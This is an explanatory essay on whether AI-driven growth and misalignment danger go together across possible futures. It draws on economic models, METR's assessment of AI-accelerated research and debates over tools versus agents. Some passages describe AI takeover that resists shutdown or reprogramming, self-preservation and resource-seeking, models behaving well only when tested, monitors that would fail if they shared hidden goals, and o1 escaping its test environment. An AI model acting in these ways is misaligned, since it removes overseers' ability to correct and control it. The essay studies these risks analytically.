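# How AI-driven prosperity and misalignment danger are correlated across possible futures

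## What it means for prosperity and danger to be correlated

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make the world much richer by automating work and speeding up invention. It could also cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction, if powerful systems pursued goals that nobody intended. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones wrote that AI could raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, and that it may pose greater risks than nuclear weapons. However likely these possibilities are, he argued, they "are correlated", because the futures in which AI brings profound gains in living standards seem to be the ones most likely to bring existential risk.

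Jones offers this as a judgement and does not measure it. Statisticians normally find a correlation by observing many cases, but only one future will happen, so nobody could measure this correlation that way. The cases here are possible futures, each with its own level of AI capability, economic growth and risk. Calling prosperity and danger correlated means that a person's uncertainty about one is related to their uncertainty about the other. If someone who holds this view learns that AI is about to make the economy ten times larger, they have a reason to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

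### Transformative AI, misalignment and catastrophe

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner define it by ability, as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Karnofsky's definition covers surveillance technology and autonomous weapons if their effects are large enough, so AI could be transformative in his sense without making anyone richer. A working definition that combines the two is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work and has effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

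An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that people did not intend. Growiec and Prettner stress that a system can be misaligned without being hostile or conscious. They give the example of a system whose goal, whatever it is, requires ever more energy. Energy is finite and humans need it too, and a sufficiently powerful system would decide who gets it. The danger in this example depends on both the system's capability (what it can do) and its propensity (how often it acts against its instructions or its users' interests when it has the chance). A weak system with bad goals could do only minor harm.

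Misalignment danger is the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. It is one danger among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions. Existential risk includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive and permanently lose the ability to shape their civilization.

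### Across futures, over time and across designs

Writers link AI's benefits to its dangers in at least three ways, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Jones's claim is about a range of possible futures, because we don't know how capable AI will become. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Economic projections also vary widely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled a modest scenario, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, and an extreme one, in which AI by then performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. If the danger is greatest in the futures where growth is greatest,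 then prosperity and danger are correlated across them. Korinek and colleagues describe how growth could differ, but checking for this correlation would also require estimates of the danger in each scenario. Their model leaves out catastrophic risks, and they attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

A different claim is that danger changes as the economy grows within a single future. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that existential risk rises with total consumption and falls with society's effort to reduce it. In Jones's summary, humanity may then be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risk but not rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe the resulting path as a curve on which danger rises with growth until enough research shifts toward protection, then falls as growth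 continues. Someone could accept this claim while being quite certain about how capable AI will become.

The remaining claim is that the more useful design for AI may also be the more dangerous one. People can build AI as a tool that assists human workers or as an agent that replaces them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, simulated both cases from 2025 to 2045. The economy with autonomous agents grew faster than the economy with tools, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and 2.6 at the median. Those who would restrict AI to tools want to guard against catastrophic risks, and if they are right about agents, usefulness and danger are correlated. The simulations address only usefulness and assume that researchers have already solved the safety problems of agents. Much of the growth gap also arises because the model ties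 the tool economy to human population growth.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that, at any given level of capability, every design were equally risky. Developers would then face no trade-off between designs, but the futures with more capable AI could still be both richer and more dangerous. The claims also have different practical implications. If the correlation is across designs, developers and governments can choose safer designs and accept less growth. If it is over time, the pace of growth and the timing of safety spending matter. A correlation across futures would hold even if nobody could influence how AI develops, because it concerns only which outcomes people should expect to occur together.

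### The sign of the correlation

Two things can be correlated because one causes the other, or because some earlier factor causes both. Falling air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* sets out the exact version that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave. Events A and B are positively correlated when

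Pr(A and B) > Pr(A) × Pr(B).

An earlier event C is the common cause of two correlated events A and B if C makes each of them more probable, and A and B are independent once we know whether C occurred. C then "screens off" the correlation.

Jones attributes both prosperity and danger to AI's capability. AI that could do the work of scientists would speed up growth, and the same ability would make it harder to stop if its goals were wrong. Prosperity and danger can therefore occur together even if growth doesn't cause the danger.

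Growiec and Prettner set out this structure as a tree of scenarios. If transformative AI does not arrive, AI poses no existential risk and does not substantially accelerate growth. If it arrives but humans keep making the key decisions, growth is faster but still limited by the speed of human decisions, and AI again poses no existential risk. In their tree, a growth explosion and extinction both require an AI takeover, after which humans can no longer interfere. In one of their illustrations, every fork has a probability of one half. The futures without a takeover, and so without an AI catastrophe, then have a total probability of 0.75. The other 0.25 divides into 0.0625 for lasting abundance and about 0.19 for extinction or permanent disempowerment, either because the AI's goals were wrong from the start or because they went wrong later and the AI resisted correction.

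The correlation in this tree is very strong, but it comes from Growiec and Prettner's assumptions. A reader who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe without taking over, or that an economy could grow explosively with humans still in charge, would draw different branches and get a weaker correlation.

Greater capability can also make a harm larger without making it more likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage a new technology does in a disaster, when people put it to harmful use, is proportional to its productivity. In their model, the probability of the disaster does not depend on productivity. They have a broad range of harms in mind, including disinformation, cyberattacks and mass unemployment, so their assumption supports a general link between benefit and harm more than a specific claim about misalignment.

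The correlation is between misalignment danger and potential prosperity, which is the living standard a future would reach if no catastrophe occurred. A catastrophe would destroy realized prosperity. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr chart several paths for GDP per person up to 2050, including one on which machines end scarcity and another on which they end humanity. They saw little evidence in 2025 for giving either extreme much weight, and they preferred a path on which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. Abundance and extinction are opposite outcomes, and no actual history can end in both, but Jones claims that the same kind of AI makes both possible.

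Even as realized outcomes, prosperity and catastrophe are only partly mutually exclusive, because growth can come first. Growiec and Prettner allow for extinction long after an AI takeover, for instance through side effects of rapid growth that build up unnoticed. Sam Altman, who had just funded the venture that became OpenAI, described a similar sequence at a conference in 2015. He said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there will be ..." (quoted by SIEPR).

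The danger could also arrive before the prosperity. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth has to wait until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that now hold back production, which he calls weak links, whereas damage to a single link can do great harm. If so, capability would still cause both growth and danger, but slow growth in a given year would be poor evidence that the danger was low.

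### An example with two futures

A small example, with illustrative numbers rather than estimates, makes these distinctions exact. In the low-capability future, AI is a useful but ordinary technology, and in the high-capability future it is transformative. Catastrophe here means extinction, after which consumption is zero.

| Future | Probability | Potential consumption (today = 1) | Chance of catastrophe in this future | Probability of this future with a catastrophe | Probability of this future without one |
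|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.594 |
| High capability | 0.4 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.320 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.086 | 0.914 |

In the rows for the two futures, the last two columns give the joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of future and outcome. Each entry is the probability of a future multiplied by the chance of catastrophe, or of no catastrophe, in that future. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.086.

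A person who knows only the separate probabilities, 0.4 for high capability and 0.086 for catastrophe, cannot reconstruct the table. The easiest approach is to assume independence, so that the chance of catastrophe is 0.086 in both futures. The probability of high capability with a catastrophe is then 0.4 × 0.086, or about 0.034, instead of the table's 0.080, and the probability of low capability with a catastrophe is about 0.052 instead of 0.006. The totals stay the same, but the high-capability future now accounts for only 40 percent of the probability of catastrophe, compared with 93 percent in the original table. It is easy to assume independence without noticing, for example by taking a growth forecast from one study and an extinction probability from another and applying the same probability to every growth scenario.

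Covariance condenses the relation into one number, positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high as the other is low. For quantities X and Y it is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] × E[Y].

With only two futures this simplifies to the two probabilities multiplied together, times the gap in potential consumption, times the gap in risk:

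0.6 × 0.4 × (10 − 1.5) × (0.20 − 0.01) ≈ 0.39.

Only the sign of the result has a direct meaning, because its size depends on the units and would change if consumption were measured in dollars. Dividing out the units gives a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. The coefficient between potential consumption and catastrophe is about 0.33, well below 1 because catastrophe usually doesn't happen even in the high-capability future.

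The covariance falls to zero if the high-capability future is no more dangerous than the other one, which is what a critic of Jones's claim would have to show. It also shrinks as people become more certain which future is coming. If the probability of high capability is 0.99, the covariance is only about 0.016, although the overall chance of catastrophe has risen to nearly 0.20. Someone convinced that AI will be extremely capable can therefore see great danger but almost no correlation between prosperity and danger across futures.

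Potential consumption has a positive covariance with catastrophe. Replacing it with realized consumption, which is set to zero after a catastrophe, changes the covariance to about −0.35 under the same beliefs about AI.

The example also simplifies by giving each future a single level of potential consumption, so that prosperity and danger are uncorrelated among futures with equally capable AI. Real futures with the same capability would differ from one another, and the correlation among them may well be negative. Bengio and colleagues point out that misuse, malfunctions and disruption can erode trust and slow adoption, which suggests that, at a given level of capability, better management would make AI both safer and more profitable. The overall covariance is the average covariance among futures with equal capability plus the covariance that comes from differences in capability. Jones's claim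 can hold even if the first term is negative, as long as the differences in capability, and in the danger that comes with it, are large enough to outweigh that term.

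## Why the same capabilities could produce growth and danger

Greater capability can raise growth and danger together only if the abilities that make AI valuable are also the ones that would make a misaligned system hard to stop. Some of the people who build AI describe it this way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written an essay on each outcome. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that AI might eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about AI of the same level arriving before society is ready for it, and lists misaligned goals among five risks to civilization. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, quotes the hopes from the 2024 essay at the start of Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, then spends most of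 his essay on how such AI could go badly.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that is smarter than the best humans in most fields, acts autonomously over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people. Each of these properties would help AI cure diseases, and would also help it escape human control if it tried to. But even if such AI could turn out well or badly, prosperity and danger might not be correlated across futures. They are correlated only if less capable AI would be both less valuable and less dangerous, and that depends on which abilities are weaker.

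### Five links from capability to growth and danger

Automated research has the most direct effect on growth. Scientists are scarce and take decades to raise and train, while an AI system that could do their work would be as easy to copy as any other program. If it also discovered how to build better AI, research would speed up further.

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that a deeper understanding of the world also gives people more power to damage it, along with more power to improve it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen's main example is the atomic bomb. Two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city if someone brings them together in the right way. This would have seemed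 absurd to anyone who did not know about relativity, particle physics and chain reactions. Nielsen expects further research to uncover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage, and he expects superintelligent AI to hasten their discovery. He does not try to prove this. In his experience, people who share the expectation tend to worry about existential risk, and others tend to dismiss it.

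A misaligned system that did its own research could find such recipes before anyone else. But Nielsen thinks the danger comes from a system's power, and that it matters little whether the system acts for itself or obeys a malicious operator. His argument therefore supports a correlation between prosperity and danger in general, including danger from misalignment.

Nielsen also discusses the objection that intelligence is not what limits science. Researchers have to observe many facts about the world, some of them over long periods, and an army of geniuses could not deduce these facts from first principles. The need for observation would slow cures and weapons alike, making the future both poorer and safer, so prosperity and danger would still be correlated. Research that produced defenses early could weaken this correlation, because it would add to prosperity while reducing danger. For example,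 a pathogen that would devastate one population is harmless to another that is already immune, and a missile matters less if an effective shield exists first. But Nielsen worries that some recipes may be extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people have invented.

Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to work on a task for days or weeks without help. It raises output because a system that needs checking only once a week can replace a worker, while one that needs checking every few minutes can only assist. But a misaligned system could use that unsupervised week to carry out many steps of a plan before anyone looked. Barak thinks this link may be weak. He describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may cut corners on its task, or pursue it so eagerly that it breaks rules its user cares about, but it does not pretend to do the task while secretly working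 toward an unrelated goal. He points out that models can already carry out long plans. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. If misalignment stays bounded, greater autonomy would cause larger accidents, but would not produce a system that works against its users for months. Barak accepts that this could change as models become more capable.

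General planning skill is valuable because a company can apply it to a supply chain, a clinical trial or a building site without buying a new system for each. The danger comes from how a good planner would pursue almost any goal. Growiec and Prettner rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that a system with any open-ended goal has reasons to preserve itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. They add that greater intelligence does not make a system's goals better, since any level of intelligence can serve any goal. A planner with a narrow task, a budget and a deadline would have much less reason to seek power, but companies may prefer to assign open-ended goals, such as increasing profits.

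Machine-speed decisions raise output wherever work now waits for someone to approve the next step. They are dangerous because a fast system can do a great deal before people notice an error and correct it. Monitors that work at the same speed would weaken this link between growth and danger. Barak proposes that AI systems watch other AI systems, and thinks the monitor could even be the stronger of the two. His proposal depends on bounded misalignment, because monitors that shared a hidden goal with the systems they watched would be useless.

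Unlike the other four, which are abilities of the system, delegated authority is something that people grant. Growiec and Prettner expect people to grant it freely. A company that lets AI make decisions can cut costs and gain market share, and competitors that would prefer to keep humans involved may have to follow. Growiec and Prettner suspect that this pressure is strongest in the military. Among companies, Anthropic may be an example. After reading the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Authority increases the possible damage because a system that already controls money, machines or weapons does not have to seize them. Laws or agreements could break the link between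 capability and authority by reserving certain decisions for people, however capable AI became, but Growiec and Prettner doubt that any one country could make such limits work while others ignored them.

### Explosive growth as a handover of decisions

If people could withhold authority from AI, an economy might use the other four abilities at much lower risk. Growiec and Prettner argue that withholding it would also mean giving up explosive growth, which makes theirs the strongest version of the common-cause argument.

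They divide production into hardware (X), which performs physical actions, and software (S), which supplies the instructions:

Y = F(X, S).

Hardware and software are complements, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Software in this sense includes human thought as well as computer programs. As long as only people can do some of the necessary thinking, their limited number and speed hold back output, however many machines the economy has. Once machines can do all of it, the economy can increase its supply of thought by building more computers, and output becomes roughly proportional to the stock of machines and computers, K:

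Y ≈ aK,

where a is a constant. Growth could then approach the pace at which computing power has historically accumulated, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20 to 30 percent a year.

Their argument also treats decisions as tasks. Someone has to choose what a factory makes, which projects get money and how an army responds to a threat. If people keep making these decisions, they remain the bottleneck. Full automation therefore includes automating high-level decisions, which is what Growiec and Prettner mean by an AI takeover. People might hand over the decisions voluntarily, without a coup. Growiec and Prettner expect the change to be irreversible, since AI would keep improving faster than humans and would resist attempts to switch it off or reprogram it. People would therefore have to get its goals right before the handover. On this account, the same handover starts both explosive growth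 and existential risk.

The tree of scenarios that they build on this premise has four probabilities, each of which assumes that the preceding steps have occurred:

- p1: transformative AI arrives within a given period.
- p2: it takes over.
- p3: its goals are misaligned from the start.
- p4: its goals are aligned at first but it is non-corrigible, so nobody can correct them if they later prove wrong.

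The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4.

If all four probabilities are 0.5, initial misalignment contributes 0.5³ = 0.125 and later misalignment contributes 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, which add up to the total of about 19 percent mentioned earlier.

Very different beliefs can lead to a similar total. The table uses three of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative cases, with their labels. They chose the inputs to match various public estimates of p(doom), and they warn against attributing the inputs to the people who made those estimates. The remaining columns follow from the formula and the tree.

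| Case | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | No takeover | Takeover and lasting abundance | Takeover and doom | Correlation between takeover and doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

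In this model, a takeover makes explosive growth possible, so the last column measures how strongly potential prosperity and catastrophe are correlated. The correlation is positive in every case because doom never occurs without a takeover. It is much lower when a takeover is likely and usually turns out well, so someone could accept Growiec and Prettner's premise in full and still expect only a weak correlation.

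### Fast growth with people still in charge

In the tree, if people keep control of transformative AI, growth speeds up somewhat but never explodes. When Growiec and Prettner later compare human welfare with and without a takeover, they leave out even that gain and assume growth without a takeover stays at its historical rate of 1.75 percent a year. The comparison therefore exaggerates what people would give up by keeping control.

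Their own theory also allows for a smaller handover. They report that explosive growth requires fully automating either production or research, but not both. A country might then automate its laboratories and leave its government, courts and army to people. Growiec and Prettner would count management and politics among the tasks that production needs, but it is less clear that research needs them in the same way. The smaller handover might still be dangerous, because a system that did all the research would understand new technology better than the officials responsible for regulating it.

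The possible speed-up also depends on how much of the work consists of human decisions. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 making decisions, and that machines learn to do the other 90 days' work a hundred times faster. The project now takes 10.9 days. Even infinitely fast machines could not get it below 10, so human decisions limit the speed-up to a factor of ten. If the whole economy faced the same limit, it could still grow by 20 percent a year for more than 12 years before reaching it. If decisions took one day in 100, the limit would be a factor of 100 and the growth could last 25 years. Growiec and Prettner are right that such growth could not continue forever unless people made fewer and fewer of the decisions. But if people need to make only a few decisions, growth could be very fast under human control over the coming decades.

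Growiec and Prettner also reply that human control would not last. If delegating the remaining decisions would make a company or a country much richer, they argue, somebody will eventually delegate them. This is a prediction about competition and politics, and governments might prove it wrong by enforcing limits on delegation. If it is right, a period of fast and fairly safe growth could come before the dangerous period.

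The other half of the premise is that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Nielsen's example of an obedient superintelligence acting for a dictator or a doomsday cult falls on a branch of their tree that they treat as safe. Adding such risks would weaken the correlation between takeover and catastrophe, but it could leave the correlation between capability and catastrophe intact, because only very capable AI would give its operator that much power.

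### AI research that AI speeds up

AI companies already use AI to develop better AI, so evidence as well as theory now supports the link through automated research. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly finds that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Ben Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the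 next year.

According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

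If AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress, it must multiply research labor by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress on methods varies with the square root of labor, so a speed-up of two to three requires four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her rough estimate is ten times as much labor.

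Ten is a speculative figure, but a different method also gives a substantial effect. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research output need not have risen eightfold, because coding is only part of research. But if the code is as good and as concise as before, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output.

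These findings bear on Growiec and Prettner's premise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), another summary of the assessment, reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. People still direct the research, yet its pace has roughly doubled. This is an example of substantial acceleration without a takeover, although it concerns one company's progress on benchmarks, not the growth of an economy, and we cannot infer from it how much further the acceleration can go. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have prevented this acceleration, but he thinks the shortage could become a constraint later.

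Anthropic treats acceleration as a warning sign as well as a source of better products. Its safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that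 the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic's prospectus still said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, although she read METR's findings as showing that it already had. Anthropic then stated in its amended S-1 securities filing of November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

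So far the evidence is stronger for the link to growth in capability than for the link to danger. METR measured how fast the models are improving, not how likely they are to act against their users.

### Time for safety work

Faster progress could raise the danger even if it had no effect on the models' goals, because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose that AI would become capable enough to take over after four years of progress at the current rate. At twice that rate it would take two years, and safety researchers working at the same pace as before would have finished half as much by then. Growiec and Prettner count short timelines and competition between companies among the reasons alignment is hard.

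Eli Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's assessment, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given this an even chance before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Barak has doubts about how a pause would work, but he finds the need to let safety research catch up the most compelling reason for one.

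The usual reply is that AI speeds up safety research too. If AI multiplies the pace of capability research by a and the pace of safety research by s, the amount of safety work completed before a given capability arrives is multiplied by s/a. Faster progress therefore leaves people better prepared if s is greater than a, and equally prepared if the two are the same.

There are reasons to expect s to be smaller. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but some central safety questions don't have clear answers, such as whether a model behaves well because of its goals or because it suspects it is being tested. Faster research also doesn't shorten the time it takes to pass laws and build institutions.

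Automated safety research also relies on systems whose own alignment is in question. Growiec and Prettner describe the industry's main strategy as a sequence of automated researchers, in which each generation helps train a slightly more capable one. In his essay for Windows on Theory, Barak treats this as a continuous process in which misalignment will either grow or shrink, because he doubts it would stay exactly constant. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink as capability increases, and thinks this depends more on investment and execution than on new discoveries. If he is right, more capable AI could be safer, and the correlation between prosperity and danger could weaken or even reverse. If misalignment grows instead, he thinks things could end badly.

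The outcome also depends on what share of their resources companies devote to safety. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

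## Proposals to get the benefits without the dangerous capabilities

An AI system that could do research would help cure diseases even if it never ran unsupervised for weeks, had no open-ended goals and controlled no money or machines. Several researchers have therefore proposed designs that can do research but lack some of these other features, which make capable AI more dangerous. They think AI's benefits come mostly from what a system knows and can work out, while misalignment danger comes mostly from a system acting on its own goals. If they are right and developers adopt such designs, a future with very capable AI could be rich without being much more dangerous than one with modest AI. Prosperity and danger would then be only weakly correlated across possible futures.

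### What each proposal would remove

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described AI systems as services that perform tasks, rather than as the single rational agent that most early studies of superintelligence imagined. He argued that the agent abstraction came from an idealized model of human decision makers, and that real AI systems were quite unlike minds. He called the full collection of services comprehensive AI services (CAIS). The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a bridge-design service would return a design after using a set amount of computing power, and then stop.

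Drexler's approach removes the open-ended goal that gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, but would keep nearly all the benefits. Drexler expected services to automate human tasks step by step but perhaps thoroughly, including the tasks that make up AI research. AI would still help to improve AI, but across many separate systems rather than inside one agent that rewrites itself.

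*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, still accepts much of this but argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A service built on a foundation model can be narrow in its use while the underlying model has general abilities, so removing the bounds would take only different instructions or a short program.

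*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", designed to have no goals, that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that account for the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities where the theories imply different answers. Developers normally create agents by rewarding a system for what it achieves. Scientist AI's training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, so training would never reward it for changing anything.

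Even a system that only answers questions can influence the world. Its forecast of a bank run, for instance, could start one. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true, the system might learn to favor forecasts that cause what they predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the system to counterfactual queries, such as what would happen if nobody read the answer. They present these methods as ways to reduce the risk that agency emerges, not as a guarantee against it.

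Scientist AI would keep the benefits of scientific understanding. It could help human researchers, check whether another system's planned action is likely to cause harm, and help people build more capable AI more safely. It would not run companies or laboratories by itself. If Growiec and Prettner are right that explosive growth requires AI to make the decisions, Scientist AI could not produce it. It would also not remove the danger of misuse that worries Nielsen, because an honest answer to a question about weapons could help a murderer.

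Specialized scientific models give up generality. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It has predicted about 200 million structures, while decades of laboratory work had determined roughly 200,000. It cannot write software, persuade anyone or make a plan, so even serious errors in its training would not lead it to resist its operators.

The benefit of such a model is large, but it is confined to one kind of work. If a step takes up a share s of the time that a project needs, a tool that makes the step instantaneous speeds up the project by a factor of

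1 / (1 − s).

Even if AI instantly completes a step that takes 5 percent of a project's time, the whole project becomes only about 5 percent faster. This calculation understates the value of tools that make new projects possible, as AlphaFold did. But it helps explain why narrow models are better suited to particular medical or scientific problems than to transforming the whole economy, where the steps they don't speed up would limit growth.

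Differential technology development changes the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For misalignment, protective technologies include secure computer systems and tools for monitoring AI. This approach does not remove any property from AI systems. It would keep the benefits of the dangerous technologies but delay some of them.

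It is unclear whether developing planning tools or agents first would be safer. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers large language models (LLMs) that can plan but do not act on their plans. They seem useful and largely harmless, so one possible policy is to promote them and restrict agents. But the essay predicts that people would build agents anyway, and those agents could then use the existing planning tools. It therefore raises the opposite possibility of speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planning tools. Both policies are based on the view that agents are the dangerous part, but only the first depends on restrictions on agents lasting.

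### The case that agents outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to pure computation will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act on their own. He reasons that a system is slow and expensive if a person must approve its every action, and that agents learn better because they can choose which information to collect and how to use their computing power.

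A system that chooses its own experiments can learn from far fewer of them. Suppose a chemical reaction works only above a certain temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a researcher wants to find that temperature to the nearest degree. A system that chooses its own experiments can test 500 degrees, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough. A system that receives results from random temperatures would need on the order of a thousand.

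The recent history of language models also supports Branwen's argument. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how, after early successes, companies made little further progress in scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They turned to reinforcement learning (RL), in which they reward a model for succeeding at tasks. This dramatically improved the models' reasoning and their ability to pursue objectives as agents, for instance when writing software, so the same kind of training made them both more useful and more agentic.

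*Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that developers cannot simply choose to get docile tools, because training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence that models take initiative, but weaker evidence that they have hidden goals, because o1 was still trying to complete its assigned task. That fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment.

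Even if developers produced a pure tool, somebody could turn it into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask the tool what to do next, carry out the answer and report the result. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool itself might recommend this if its operator asks for the best plan that uses the operator's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be better than anything else at carrying out the plan. The operator could rule out plans that make the AI an agent, but would then have to accept a worse one.

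Defenders of tool AI reply that choosing experiments is a limited kind of agency. The system in the temperature example could run its ten tests within a fixed budget, report the result and stop, which would make it a service in Drexler's sense. They also note that trading programs already act too fast for a person to approve each trade, but within tight limits. On their view, Branwen's argument shows that some freedom to act is valuable, but not that it has to be open-ended.

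Much of an agent's intelligence may also come from a part that only predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, a company could sell most of that intelligence as a tool and allow autonomy only where the benefit justified the risk. But the tool would also be easier to turn into an agent, because little would have to be added.

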